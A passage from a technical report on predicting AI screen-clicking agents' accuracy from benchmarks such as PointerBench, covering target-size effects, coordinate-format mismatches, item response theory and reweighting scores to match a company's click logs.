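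A cleaner experiment varies the size of the same target. The search methods that Li and colleagues tried come close to this. In the simplest one, the model makes a first guess, the software cuts the screenshot into quarters, and the model looks again at the quarter that contains its guess. A target in that quarter now takes up four times as much of the image. Li and colleagues found that narrowing the search area in ways like this raised accuracy, but cropping also removes distractors, which probably explains some of the gain.

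### PointerBench

PointerBench, from October 2026, has 1,500 items in three suites of 500. The targets in the spreadsheet suite are cells, headers, borders, corners and the handles that resize rows and columns. The targets in the text suite are words, single characters, punctuation marks and positions between characters, half of them in English and the rest in five other European languages. The professional suite has five items from each of 100 programs. All the screens are generated, including those in the professional suite, so the suites are better for finding out what a model can hit than what users will ask of it.

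Most items require a point inside the target. In the text suite, 134 items require a rectangle around a word, a line or a field on an invoice. A rectangle counts as correct if it covers at least 90% of the target and at least 70% of its area lies on the target.

Sacco and colleagues sorted the targets by area and compared accuracy on the largest and smallest quarters. Accuracy was 10.7 percentage points higher on the largest quarter, averaged across the combinations of model and suite. They add that the gap varies between suites and that size doesn't fully explain the errors.

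This average may well understate the effect for models that people would consider deploying. Of the 37 general-purpose models on the leaderboard, 22 scored about 10% or less, and a model that misses nearly everything can't have much of a gap. If the average covers those 37 models and the 22 weak ones had no gap, the other 15 would have an average gap of about 26 points.

The next table gives scores for four leading general-purpose models and, below them, four specialist systems built to operate screens. The MVP method combines a model's answers from several views of the same screenshot.

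| Model | Sheets | Text | Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8% | 63.2% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8% | 53.4% | 82.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.0% | 46.6% | 79.4% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP | 68.4% | 34.0% | 75.4% | 59.3% |
| GTA1-32B | 65.0% | 29.6% | 70.2% | 54.9% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 64.2% | 25.8% | 73.6% | 54.5% |
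| OpenCUA-32B | 66.0% | 19.4% | 67.4% | 50.9% |

The leading general models do best on the suite with the largest median target and worst on the one with the smallest, as we would expect if accuracy depended on target size. The nine best general models all did better on spreadsheets than on professional screens, where the median target is smaller, but all 39 specialist configurations did better on professional screens, contrary to that expectation.

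Dividing the items more finely helps explain this. UI-Venus-2-9B hit 89% to 100% of spreadsheet cells and headers but only 31.6% to 55.8% of borders and resize handles. It got only 3.0% right (one item out of 33) when the instruction described a cell by its offset from another cell, even though this doesn't change the cell's size. The strongest models have mostly solved that problem (Fable gets 98.3% of these items right), but they still miss some of the thinnest targets. Fable hits every ordinary cell but only 78.1% of row-resize handles.

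In the text suite, Fable hits 90.2% of words, 70.4% of single characters and 64.7% of cursor positions. Cursor positions immediately before, after or between words are particularly hard, and no leading general model hits more than half of them. This matters for people who edit documents. Logging software is also worst at measuring their clicks in text.

#### Rank reversals

The ranking of the models changes from suite to suite. Opus ranks first on spreadsheets, and Fable ranks first on text and professional screens. Among the specialists, MVP leads in every suite, but the second-place model is OpenCUA-32B on spreadsheets, GTA1-32B on text and UI-Venus-2-9B on professional screens.

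Many of these reversals are small enough to be chance. On 500 items, a score of 82% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so Sol's 0.8-point lead over Opus on professional screens is too small to show that Sol is better there. The full leaderboard has a much clearer reversal, in which GPT-5.6 Sol Pro leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 9.8 points on spreadsheets but trails it by 12.4 points on text and 8.2 on professional screens. Given these results, an accounts department and a publisher could reasonably choose different models.

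Sol Pro scored lower overall than the ordinary Sol. This may be partly because Sacco and colleagues counted a response as a failure if it reached its token limit before giving an answer. A buyer should find out whether Sol Pro would also run out of tokens in deployment.

#### The wrong coordinates

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1%, hardly better than the 0.3% for clicking the middle of the screen every time. The prompt asked for positions in pixels, but Gemini mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The centre of a 1024 by 768 image is (500, 500) on that scale and (512, 384) in pixels. If a target is at the centre, a perfect answer on the wrong scale, read as pixels, lands 12 pixels too far to the left and 116 pixels too low. When Sacco and colleagues converted the answers to pixels, Gemini's score rose to 78.1%, slightly above Sol's, and Qwen3.8 Max's rose from 2.8% to 55.4%.

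A company whose software passes Gemini's coordinates straight to the mouse should expect accuracy of about 3.1%, while one whose software converts them first should expect about 78.1%. The 3.1% score and the list of missed items give little indication of which targets are hard for Gemini. The vertical error grows with distance from the top of the image, so an analysis of the raw answers by target size would mostly reflect where the targets happened to be.

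The specialists did not have this problem, because Sacco and colleagues used each one's own prompt and coordinate format. UI-Venus-2-9B also uses a 0 to 1,000 scale and scored 54.5%. The test therefore differed slightly between the general models and the specialists.

A second format mismatch lowers the specialists' scores. Those that can only output a point get zero on all 134 items that ask for a rectangle. Without those items, the best specialist hits 170 of 366 text targets (46%) and Fable hits 273 (75%). Fable's lead shrinks from 36 percentage points to 28, which is still large.

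### Why targets of the same size differ in difficulty

#### Icons and text

Icons are harder to hit than text in nearly every test that scores the two separately. In PointerBench's professional suite, Fable, Opus, Sol and Luna hit 89.0% to 92.9% of text targets and 70.0% to 75.3% of icons. Icons make up 38% of the items and 57% of the four models' failures.

Icons may be harder partly because they are often smaller than labelled buttons, but a model also has to know what an icon means. Xie and colleagues tested this by rewriting OSWorld-G's instructions so that they required no knowledge of the software. For instance, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar. Accuracy generally rose even though the screenshots and targets stayed the same, so part of the difficulty came from having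 to know the software.

Training on the target programs can have an even larger effect. Feizi and colleagues trained GroundNext-7B on GroundCUA and compared it with GTA1-7B. The two models score similarly on ScreenSpot-Pro, at 52.9% and 50.1%, but on UI-Vision GroundNext gets 60.3% and GTA1 25.7%. This is probably because GroundCUA covers the same programs as UI-Vision, and Feizi and colleagues treat that benchmark as familiar to their model. A company whose staff use unusual or in-house software should expect its agents to have the same disadvantage as GTA1.

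#### Targets that aren't there

Some instructions have no correct click. An agent might be told to open Firefox when the screen shows no Firefox icon, perhaps because another model planned the step wrongly. OSWorld-G has 54 items like this, nearly a tenth of the total, and the right answer is to refuse.

In 2025, most models refused none of the 54 impossible instructions, including UI-TARS-72B, OpenAI's Operator and all three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused the most, at 38.9%, although its overall score of 45.2% was well below UI-TARS-72B's 57.1%. Xie and colleagues included more than 2.6 million examples of impossible instructions in their own training data, but their models still refused only four of the 54 (7.4%).

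A curve of accuracy against target size can't cover items whose target is absent, because an absent target has no size. A forecaster needs a separate bin for these items and an estimate of how often they come up in deployment. That estimate has to come from the agent's own logs rather than human click logs, because people rarely try to click on something they can see isn't there.

#### MedSPOT's size thresholds

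The boundary between small and medium targets is somewhat arbitrary, so a result may depend on where it is set. MedSPOT counts a target as small if it covers less than 0.04% of the screen and large if it covers at least 0.3%. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, those areas equal squares about 29 and 79 pixels wide. Shakeel and colleagues repeated their analysis with stricter and looser thresholds and found that small targets were the hardest each time. They conclude that the difficulty is intrinsic and doesn't come from the choice of threshold.

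Varying the size thresholds was a good check, but the number of small targets ranged from 1 to 1,421 depending on the thresholds, and accuracy on a single target means almost nothing. MedSPOT has only 597 annotated screens, so the larger figure presumably counts attempts by several models. Moving the threshold also can't separate the effect of size from the effects of related features, such as being an icon in a crowded toolbar.

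MedSPOT's classification of errors gives some idea of how many failures target size doesn't explain. It records 207 failures for GPT-5, of which 27 were on small targets. Only three of the other 180 were near misses. GPT-5 usually clicked somewhere else entirely, most often in the toolbar at the top of the screen. Some of these clicks may be coordinate errors like Gemini's, but a slightly larger target would have prevented very few of these failures.

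The scoring rule can also change the apparent effect of target size. The benchmark's top model, GUI-Actor, gets five guesses at each target, and a guess counts if it comes within 14 pixels, so an icon 10 pixels wide is in effect 38 pixels wide. When Shakeel and colleagues allowed GUI-Actor only one guess, the share of tasks it completed fell from 43.5% to 28.0%, below Qwen3-VL and UI-TARS, which were already limited to one guess.

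#### Intended and realized difficulty

ComponentBench separates a task's intended difficulty from the difficulty of the finished page. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task descriptions and rated each one on seven scales, including how much precision it would require and how crowded the choices would be. Another AI system then built the pages. A task meant to be hard because the target has similar neighbours might turn out easy if the page spaces them widely.

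Guan and colleagues therefore measured the finished pages. They recorded a person carrying out each task, and a program replayed the recording in a browser and measured the page before and after every action. The replay opens menus and panels that a screenshot of the starting page would not show. The measurements include the smallest target's size, the spacing between targets, the number of clickable elements nearby, the colour contrast and the number of open pop-up layers.

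The program measures 16 of the 24 features on the page and takes the other eight, such as the tolerance for error, from general information about the type of control. Those eight are less informative, since two sliders of very different lengths may get the same value. Guan and colleagues scale each feature between its lowest and highest values, average the features in each of the seven scales, and convert each average to a rating from 1 to 5.

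Among the intended ratings, precision best predicted the failure rate, with a correlation of 0.44. The correlation was 0.31 for how hard the target is to find and hit, 0.23 for crowded choices and 0.09 for the need to tell similar items apart. Most of these figures were higher when the agent saw only the screenshot. A correlation of 0.44 is useful, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between tasks. Measured features should predict failure better than a designer's guesses, but these correlations can't confirm that because they were calculated from the guesses.

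### Item response theory

There is a way to estimate difficulty without deciding what causes it, which is to look at who gets each item right. An item that nearly every model misses is hard, whatever the reason. Item response theory turns this idea into a statistical model. Its simplest version, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The probability of a right answer is

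P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

If the agent's ability θ equals the item's difficulty b, P is 50%. P rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 95% when it is three units above. To fit the model, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table of right and wrong answers most probable. Only the difference between θ and b enters the formula, so the analyst has to fix the zero point, usually by setting the average difficulty to zero.

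The method is useful for maintaining a benchmark. It can put models on one scale even if they answered different items, as long as enough items overlap. It also helps find suspicious items. If a large, plainly labelled button is as hard as a 5-pixel icon, the annotator may have drawn the rectangle in the wrong place.

The estimated difficulties depend on which models were tested. The formula implies that the gap in difficulty between two items is the same for every test-taker. In PointerBench, however, if each suite is treated as a single item, changing one model's reasoning setting reverses which of two suites is harder. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna gets 58.8% on spreadsheets and 68.8% on professional screens, which makes spreadsheets harder by 0.43 units. With medium reasoning, it gets 92.0% and 79.4% on the same items, which makes spreadsheets easier by 1.09 units.

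Spreadsheets would likewise look like the harder suite if the pool were mostly specialists, and like the easier one if it consisted of the best general models. If the pool included several models using the wrong coordinate scale, items near the top of the screen would look easier than they are.

Rasch's formula also rules out genuine rank reversals, because it gives the agent with the higher θ the better chance on every item. Any reversal in the results would have to be luck. This assumption is a poor fit when the concern is that a benchmark ranks two agents in the wrong order. A common extension gives each item its own slope, but the agent with the higher ability still has the better chance on every item. To allow for reversals, the model needs at least two abilities per agent, such as precision and knowledge of what icons mean.

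If every model gets an item right, the best-fitting difficulty for that item is minus infinity, which only means that we can't tell from the data how easy it is. Analysts can get a finite estimate by adding assumptions, but for routine office clicks the estimate would depend mostly on those assumptions.

The biggest obstacle to forecasting is that a click in a company's log has no difficulty score, because nobody has run 30 models on it. The company could do so for a sample, but it would have to mark the correct targets, write an instruction for each click and send its screenshots to every provider. The target's size, crowding and element type are cruder measures of difficulty, but the company can get them straight from the log, in the same way as for a benchmark item.

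The two approaches work well together. An analyst can model each item's difficulty as a sum of measured features,

b = w0 + w1 × (feature 1) + w2 × (feature 2) + …

and estimate the weights from the benchmark answers. The formula then gives a predicted difficulty for any logged click whose features are known. The items that it predicts worst are worth looking at by hand. If most of them turn out to be icons, for example, the analyst should add a feature for icons.

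### Choosing the bins

The first rule is to use only properties that can be measured in both the benchmark and the click log. This excludes "items that GPT-5.6 Luna misses" and a designer's rating of difficulty. The target's short side and crowding are both suitable, and the table of logged clicks already uses them. Most companies should also record whether the target contains text. Cursor positions in text and the thin edges that people drag need their own category, because their short side is tiny and current models are much worse at them. Absent targets also need a separate category.

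Size bins should have the same fixed pixel boundaries as the table of logged clicks. Quartiles are convenient for describing one benchmark, but the smallest quarter of targets covers a different range of sizes in PointerBench's text suite, in its spreadsheet suite and in an office's clicks.

Sorting by more properties leaves fewer benchmark items in each bin, just as it leaves fewer logged clicks. Four sizes, two levels of crowding and three types of target make 24 bins. Spread evenly, PointerBench's 1,500 items would put about 62 in each bin, and an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 5 points. In practice the items would be spread much less evenly. PointerBench has only 23 items on punctuation marks, so a single item changes that score by more than 4 points.

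Bins can therefore be merged where the difference is small. If crowding makes no difference to an agent's accuracy on targets above 32 pixels, one bin will do for all of them. Language is an example of a property that most users of PointerBench could leave out. Fable scores 69.6% on both the English and the non-English text items, and Sol's two scores differ by 0.4 points. (All six languages use the Latin alphabet, so this may not hold for a company that works in Japanese.)

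Fitting a smooth curve is another way to manage with fewer items. The analyst assumes that each halving of the target's short side lowers the log odds of a hit by a constant amount, and estimates that amount from all the items together. If the amount is 0.5, an agent that hits 90% of its 32-pixel targets would hit about 85% at 16 pixels, and one that starts at 97% would hit about 95%. The curve gives steadier estimates for bins with few items, but it can be badly wrong if accuracy collapses below some size, as the argument about image patches suggests it might. Plotting the raw bins next to the curve is a useful check before trusting it.

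The analyst should set the boundaries before anyone looks at the scores, since otherwise it is easy to pick ones that favour a preferred agent. Afterwards, the analyst can move them, as Shakeel and colleagues did, and see whether the forecast changes. If moving a boundary from 16 pixels to 12 changes which agent does better, there are too few data to choose between the agents.

Finally, the agent has to be tested as the company will use it, with the same image size, coordinate format, amount of reasoning and information about the page. GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of ComponentBench's tasks when it received the list of page elements and 48.9% when it had only the screenshot, so accuracy measured with one kind of input can't be used to predict accuracy with the other.

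## Reweighting the score, with a worked example

Once a company has a table of its clicks and an agent's hit rate in each bin, it can correct a benchmark score with simple arithmetic, but working out how far to trust the corrected score takes longer.

### The calculation

1. Sort the benchmark's items into the same bins as the logged clicks.
2. Calculate the agent's accuracy in each bin.
3. Take each bin's share of the clicks in deployment from the click logs.
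4. Multiply each bin's accuracy by its deployment share and add up the results.

In symbols,

forecast = d1 × a1 + d2 × a2 + …

where d is a bin's deployment share and a is the agent's accuracy in it. Pollsters do the same when they have reached too many pensioners and know from the census how many there should be. They call it post-stratification.

All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Smallest side | Benchmark share | Deployment share | Weight per item | Model A | Model B |
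|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16 px | 50% | 5% | 0.10 | 60% | 70% |
| 16 to under 24 px | 30% | 35% | 1.17 | 85% | 82% |
| 24 to 48 px | 15% | 40% | 2.67 | 95% | 90% |
| Over 48 px | 5% | 20% | 4.00 | 97% | 93% |

With the benchmark's own shares, A scores 0.50 × 60 + 0.30 × 85 + 0.15 × 95 + 0.05 × 97, or 74.6%, and B scores 77.8%. With the deployment shares, A scores 0.05 × 60 + 0.35 × 85 + 0.40 × 95 + 0.20 × 97, or 90.2%, and B scores 86.8%. Reweighting therefore turns B's lead of about 3 points into a deficit of about 3. In 10,000 deployment clicks, A would miss 985 and B would miss 1,320. B is better only on targets under 16 pixels, which make up half of the benchmark but only 5% of deployment clicks.

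The "weight per item" column leads to the same answer by another route. It is the bin's deployment share divided by its benchmark share. If every item in the bin counts that many times, the ordinary average of all the items comes out at 90.2% for A and 86.8% for B. This version is handy for software that expects one weight per item, and it shows where the forecast is fragile, since each target over 48 pixels now counts 40 times as much as each tiny one. (A company might also want to give extra weight to clicks where a miss does harm, but that is a separate question from how often the agent will miss.)

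*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites test questions in the styles of different people. Some questions never produced a usable rewrite, so the new set had a different mix of easy and hard questions from the original. The paper corrects this with post-stratification. It sorts the original questions into ten groups by the models' average performance, then restores each group's original share. An office can't group its logged clicks this way because they have no difficulty scores.

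Some benchmarks shift the weights in the opposite direction. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that look after computing infrastructure, weights each check within a task by its failure rate plus 0.1. An agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest scores about 0.53 instead of 0.875. If we applied this weighting to the example, using the average of A's and B's accuracy as each bin's pass rate, targets under 16 pixels would make up 67% of the score and B's lead would grow to 5.5 points. Such weights help tell strong agents apart on hard material, but for this office they would give a worse forecast than the plain average.

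*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems that do well at some tasks and badly at others, recommends deployment weights for general language benchmarks too. It also suggests reporting how widely results vary between tasks. That is good advice here, because the 90.2% score doesn't show that A misses two in five of the smallest targets.

### Effective sample size and standard errors

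Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 items, so that the four bins hold 500, 300, 150 and 50. After reweighting, most of the score depends on the last two bins, which have only 200 items between them. The usual summary of this loss is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 2,280. Dividing the square of the first sum by the second gives 1,000,000 ÷ 2,280, or about 439, so the reweighted score is roughly as precise as one from 439 equally weighted items. The 50 largest targets contribute 800 of the 2,280, and the 500 smallest contribute 5.

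This is only a rule of thumb because it ignores how much the results vary within each bin. For the actual standard error, each bin contributes

d² × a × (1 − a) ÷ (number of items in the bin)

and the standard error is the square root of the total. That gives 1.13 points for A and 1.45 for B. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 1.13² + 1.45², or 1.83 points. A's lead of 3.35 points is then about 1.8 standard errors, slightly short of the 1.96 that people usually ask for before they call a difference significant.

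B's original lead was no more certain, at 1.7 standard errors by the same calculation with the benchmark's shares. Reweighting reduced the effective sample by more than half but hardly reduced precision, because it moved weight to easy targets, on which both models nearly always succeed. A company whose clicks were mostly on tiny targets would lose more precision by reweighting a benchmark made mostly of big ones.

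#### Comparing the models item by item

The assumption of independent errors is too pessimistic. Both models answered the same items, and they probably found many of the same ones hard. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

so the comparison gets more precise the more often the models succeed and fail together. Among the 300 items between 16 and 24 pixels, A hits 255 and B hits 246. With independent errors, they would disagree on about 83 items. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, they would disagree on about 42, and a net gain of nine items is stronger evidence when it comes out of 42 disagreements than out of 83. With that correlation in every bin, the standard error of A's overall lead falls from 1.83 to 1.32 points, and the lead becomes 2.5 standard errors.

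*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this gain "free" because it needs no extra items, and encourages laboratories to publish the differences between models with their standard errors and correlations. For reweighting, a full list of the items each model got right would be even more useful, because a correlation calculated with the benchmark's weights may not hold with a company's own weights.

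A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the difference between two models' scores usually has about the same variance as one model's score. For two models of similar accuracy, that implies a correlation of about 0.5.

Wang also separates the noise that comes from the choice of questions from the noise that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. Running the test several times and averaging reduces only the second kind, so it won't make a sample of 50 large buttons more representative of all large buttons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two models is 6 points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and between 1 and 2 with both pairing and averaging. Clicks may vary less from run to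 run than written programs do, so a tester should measure this variation before paying for repeats.

Items that share a screenshot are a further complication because a model that misreads the screen may miss all of them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares two corrections for this. One takes the correlations within each group of items directly from the results, and the other assumes that every pair of items in a group is equally correlated. If the two corrections disagree, some groups probably contain near-duplicates and others don't.

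### The benchmark as a distribution of difficulty

The four bins are a coarse version of the approach in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which places every item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The paper treats a benchmark of n items as n equal weights at n points on the scale, and calls this an empirical measure. If s(z) is a model's expected accuracy at difficulty z, the benchmark score is the average of s(z) over those points. The score that matters for a particular use, such as a company's mix of clicks, is the average of s(z) over the distribution of difficulty in that use.

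#### How far apart two distributions are

Sun and colleagues measure the mismatch by the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest amount of movement needed to shift the benchmark's weight along the scale until it matches the deployment distribution, where movement is the sum of each portion of weight times the distance it travels.

In the invented example, the four size bins are equally spaced from 0 for targets over 48 pixels to 1 for those under 16 pixels, so each step is a third of the scale. Turning the benchmark's shares into the deployment shares requires moving 45% of the weight across the step between the two smallest sizes, 40% across the next step and 15% across the last. These percentages add up to 100%, so the distance is 1 × 1/3, or about 0.33.

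#### The bound on rank reversals

Their first theorem says that the lead of one model over another can't differ between the benchmark and deployment by more than

L × W

where W is the Wasserstein distance and L is the steepest rate at which the lead changes along the difficulty scale. The proof is short. If a bit of weight moves a distance x, the lead it contributes changes by at most L times x, and adding this up over all the weight gives the bound. If the lead in deployment is larger than L × W, the benchmark must rank the two models in the right order. By the same inequality, a benchmark lead larger than L × W must survive in deployment.

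In the example, A's lead goes from −10 points on the smallest targets to +3 on the next size. That is a change of 13 points over a third of the scale, so L is 39 and L × W is 13 points. A's overall lead changed by 6.5 points, from −3.15 to +3.35, which is well within the bound. Neither overall lead is close to 13 points, so the theorem can't rule out the reversal that occurs here.

A second version of the theorem accounts for the randomness of a finite test. With 1,000 items, one attempt at each and 95% confidence, it adds 8.6 points to the bound. Ten attempts at each item would reduce this to 2.7 points. These figures are conservative because they hold for any pattern of results, so the ordinary standard errors above are more useful for a particular pair of models.

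The bound shows that a reversal requires both a benchmark with the wrong mix of difficulties and a lead that depends strongly on difficulty. It is less useful as a tool, because finding L requires both models' accuracy along the whole difficulty scale, and anyone who has that and the deployment shares can reweight the score directly.

#### When nothing is known about deployment

Sun and colleagues also argue for equal weight along the difficulty scale as the default. They prove that when we know one model's average lead across the whole scale but not where on the scale the lead occurs, equal weight is the only choice that preserves the average lead in the worst case.

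For example, one model may lead another by 20 points on the easy half of a benchmark and tie it on the hard half, or the reverse. If the easy half gets 80% of the weight, the model's overall lead is 16 points in the first case and 4 in the second. With equal weights, it is 10 points in both.

This is a sensible default for a public leaderboard, but the result depends on how the scale is divided into bins. Equal weight on the four bins would give A 84.3% and B 83.8%, nearly a tie. Splitting the smallest bin into two, each with the original bin's accuracy, would put B ahead. A company that has any information about its clicks should use that instead, and Sun and colleagues say their default is meant for cases where no such information exists.

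#### Coverage gaps

A benchmark can also have gaps, which are ranges of difficulty with no items. If a model improves only on tasks in a gap, its score won't change. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to a range no wider than the largest gap can be undetectable no matter how many times the test is repeated, but that enough repetition will reveal any improvement over a wider range.

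To fill gaps, a program called BenchFill has a language model rewrite existing items towards a chosen difficulty, then measures the difficulty of the results. Adding three new items per benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. For a click test, the equivalent might be redrawing the same screenshot with a button at a new size.

#### Results on 25 benchmarks

They applied both measures to 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and other fields, none of which tests clicking. Most of the difficulties come from fitting a Rasch model to the answers of 12 language models. Ten benchmarks had a distance of at least 0.10 from equal weight along the difficulty scale. ScienceQA was the furthest at 0.178 and CORE-Bench Hard the closest at 0.036. Eight benchmarks had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale, including HumanEval, even though it has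 164 items.

These distances don't show that ten benchmarks are bad, because the deployment distribution for most jobs is surely not uniform either, and a benchmark full of easy questions may be close to what some users need.

The theory is about rank reversals, which Rasch's formula rules out. Sun and colleagues tried more flexible models, but the simple one did better on a standard statistical criterion for 21 of the 25 benchmarks, and the versions with two or three abilities per model mostly failed to converge. The simple model may well be the best they could fit to these data, but that is weak evidence that models differ in only one kind of ability, and the PointerBench results suggest that they differ in more than one.

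#### Calibration by discarding items

The paper's appendix describes a way to correct a benchmark without weights. The user chooses a number of items to keep, k, and divides the desired difficulty distribution into k slices of equal probability. For each slice in turn, the program picks the unused item whose difficulty is closest to the slice's midpoint. The score on this smaller benchmark is an ordinary average.

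Sun and colleagues tested this on eight mathematics benchmarks, aiming for equal weight along the scale. For each benchmark, they compared its ranking of the models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while discarding items at random gave 0.895. Three-fifths of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three of the eight didn't improve. The ranking from the other seven benchmarks is also only a stand-in for the ranking in a real use.

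If a test takes a lot of resources to run, discarding items saves more than reweighting because later runs can use the smaller set. But it wastes data if the test has already been run. In the invented example, the 50 largest targets must make up 20% of the new set, so an exact match can have at most 250 items, well below the effective sample of 439 from reweighting.

### Bins with few or no items

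Dividing one distribution by another to get weights is called importance weighting. It can go wrong in several ways, and the easiest to spot is when a bin contains tasks that people do at work but none from the benchmark. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) call this "support shift" in *Mandoline*, a method for estimating accuracy on new data.

The item weights can hide a missing bin, because many programs rescale them to add up to 1, which gives the missing bin's share to the others. Suppose the benchmark had no targets over 48 pixels. Rescaling would give A a score of 88.4%, but we'd only know that A hits between 70.8% and 90.8% of the clicks, depending on how it does on the missing fifth.

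The quickest fix is to merge the empty or sparse bin with a neighbour, which works if the agent is about equally accurate in both. If we merge the two largest sizes in the example, A's forecast changes from 90.2% to 90.1% and its lead from 3.35 points to 3.4. If we merge the two smallest, A's forecast drops to 85.2% and its lead to under one point, because the merged bin is mostly tiny targets, which people rarely click at work.

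Another common remedy is to cap the weights. A cap of 3 lowers the weight of the largest targets from 4 to 3, raises the effective sample size from 439 to 468, and lowers A's forecast to 89.8%. This improves precision slightly but adds a small bias. Capping helps more when a few items have weights of 50 or 100. Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't fix the cause of the uneven weights, which is that the benchmark has too few items of the right kind.

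Collecting more items addresses this if they go in the right size bins. Adding 100 items to each of the two largest sizes would raise the effective sample size from 439 to 758 and put A's lead at 2.2 standard errors, even if the errors are independent. Adding the same 200 items to the smallest size, as benchmark builders tend to do, would raise the effective sample size by less than one. Screenshots of 200 ordinary buttons from the company's own software would be far more useful for a forecast.

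If a whole kind of click is missing, another benchmark may have it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* proposes a mixture for rare and difficult tasks,

(1 − π) × (usage-weighted score) + π × (score on the rare tasks)

where π is the share of such tasks in deployment. Suppose that 4% of an office's clicks place a cursor in text, that none of the four bins includes them, and that A hits 65% of the cursor positions in a separate test. The forecast would fall from 90.2% to 89.1%.

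### Accuracy that changes between the test and the job

Reweighting corrects for how often each kind of target occurs, but not for differences in the agent's accuracy on the same kind of target between the benchmark and the office.

The bins can cause this. The "under 16 pixels" bin might contain mostly 6-pixel icons in the benchmark and mostly 14-pixel checkboxes in the office, in which case 60% underestimates accuracy in the office. Accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to the bins, such as a blurry remote-desktop connection or a company's home-made icons.

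Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how badly importance weighting can do in this situation. Their model predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave. They first changed the mix of customers so that more of them rarely used the service. Importance weighting did well here, estimating the model's F1-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 from assuming no change.

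Next they simulated a database fault that recorded zero activity for half of the company's customers. In the data, this again looked like a fall in activity, but many of the customers recorded as inactive were still listening every day and had no intention of leaving. Importance weighting treated them like the truly inactive customers in the old data, and its error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change.

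The same thing could happen to a company that sees targets getting smaller in its agent's screenshots. If staff have started using a program with smaller buttons, the company should reweight the score. If the agent's software has started shrinking the screenshots, the buttons are also blurrier than benchmark targets of the same size. New weights will then make the forecast too optimistic, and the company should fix the software instead.

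It helps to work out how large a discrepancy would change the decision. In the example, 40% of clicks fall in the bin from 24 to 48 pixels, so if A's accuracy there is 5 points lower in deployment than in the test, its forecast drops by 2 points. A would lose its lead if its accuracy in that bin were 8.4 points lower and B's were unchanged. Whether that is plausible depends on the software. Splitting bins where accuracy clearly varies and taking some test items from the company's own screens will each prevent some errors of this kind. Ruling out the rest requires a comparison with live results.

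### Uncertain deployment shares

The shares are estimated from a limited number of clicks and people. If 1,000 clicks from ten people are equivalent to about 168 independent ones, as in the earlier calculation, sampling error in the shares adds about 0.7 points of uncertainty to A's forecast. Combining this with the 1.13 points from the benchmark items gives a total of 1.3 points. Sampling error in the shares adds only about 0.25 points of uncertainty to A's lead, because a change in the shares usually moves both models' forecasts in the same direction.

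Systematic errors are more worrying. Click logs tend to miss small targets, by an unknown amount. The best response is to recompute the forecasts with several plausible tables of shares. If targets under 16 pixels are really 15% of the clicks instead of 5%, and the other bins keep their proportions, A's forecast falls from 90.2% to 87.0% and its lead from 3.35 points to 1.9. The two models tie when these targets reach 29% of the clicks. A company that is confident the true share is below 20% can choose A, but it should be more careful about promising a 90% hit rate.

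*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweights MMLU, a test of language models in many academic subjects. It sets out three tables of weights in advance. The first weights all subjects equally, the second weights them by number of questions, and the third doubles the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The scores changed, but the ranking of the models didn't. Llama-3-70B-Instruct led Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct by between 9.8 and 10.7 points under all three tables.

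That result is a useful check on the invented example, which was built to produce a reversal. The analyst should set the tables, like the bin boundaries, before anyone sees the scores.

### Slices, matched averages and confidence scores

Reweighting is easy with four size bins, but a company may suspect that a dozen properties matter. Machine-learning researchers have developed several methods for this problem, all of which start from labelled test data and unlabelled data from the new setting. None of the experiments below tested agents on computer-use tasks.

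#### Mandoline

Chen and colleagues ask the user to write "slicing functions", yes-or-no rules that each mark one property. For clicks, the rules might be "the short side is under 16 pixels" or "the target has no text". Non-overlapping size bins are the simplest case, but rules can also overlap and can sometimes be wrong, and the user can state roughly how reliable each one is. Mandoline estimates weights from how often each combination of answers occurs in the two data sets.

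Mandoline works very well if the rules capture what changed. In one experiment, a model classified photos of faces as male or female. It was 97.5% accurate on sharp photos and 91% accurate on blurry ones. Blurry photos made up 1% of the old data and 30% of the new. Mandoline's estimate of the new accuracy was off by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative and 1.74 for the uncorrected score. Post-stratification by hand would do about as well here, because 0.70 × 97.5 + 0.30 × 91 gives 95.6%, which matches the true accuracy.

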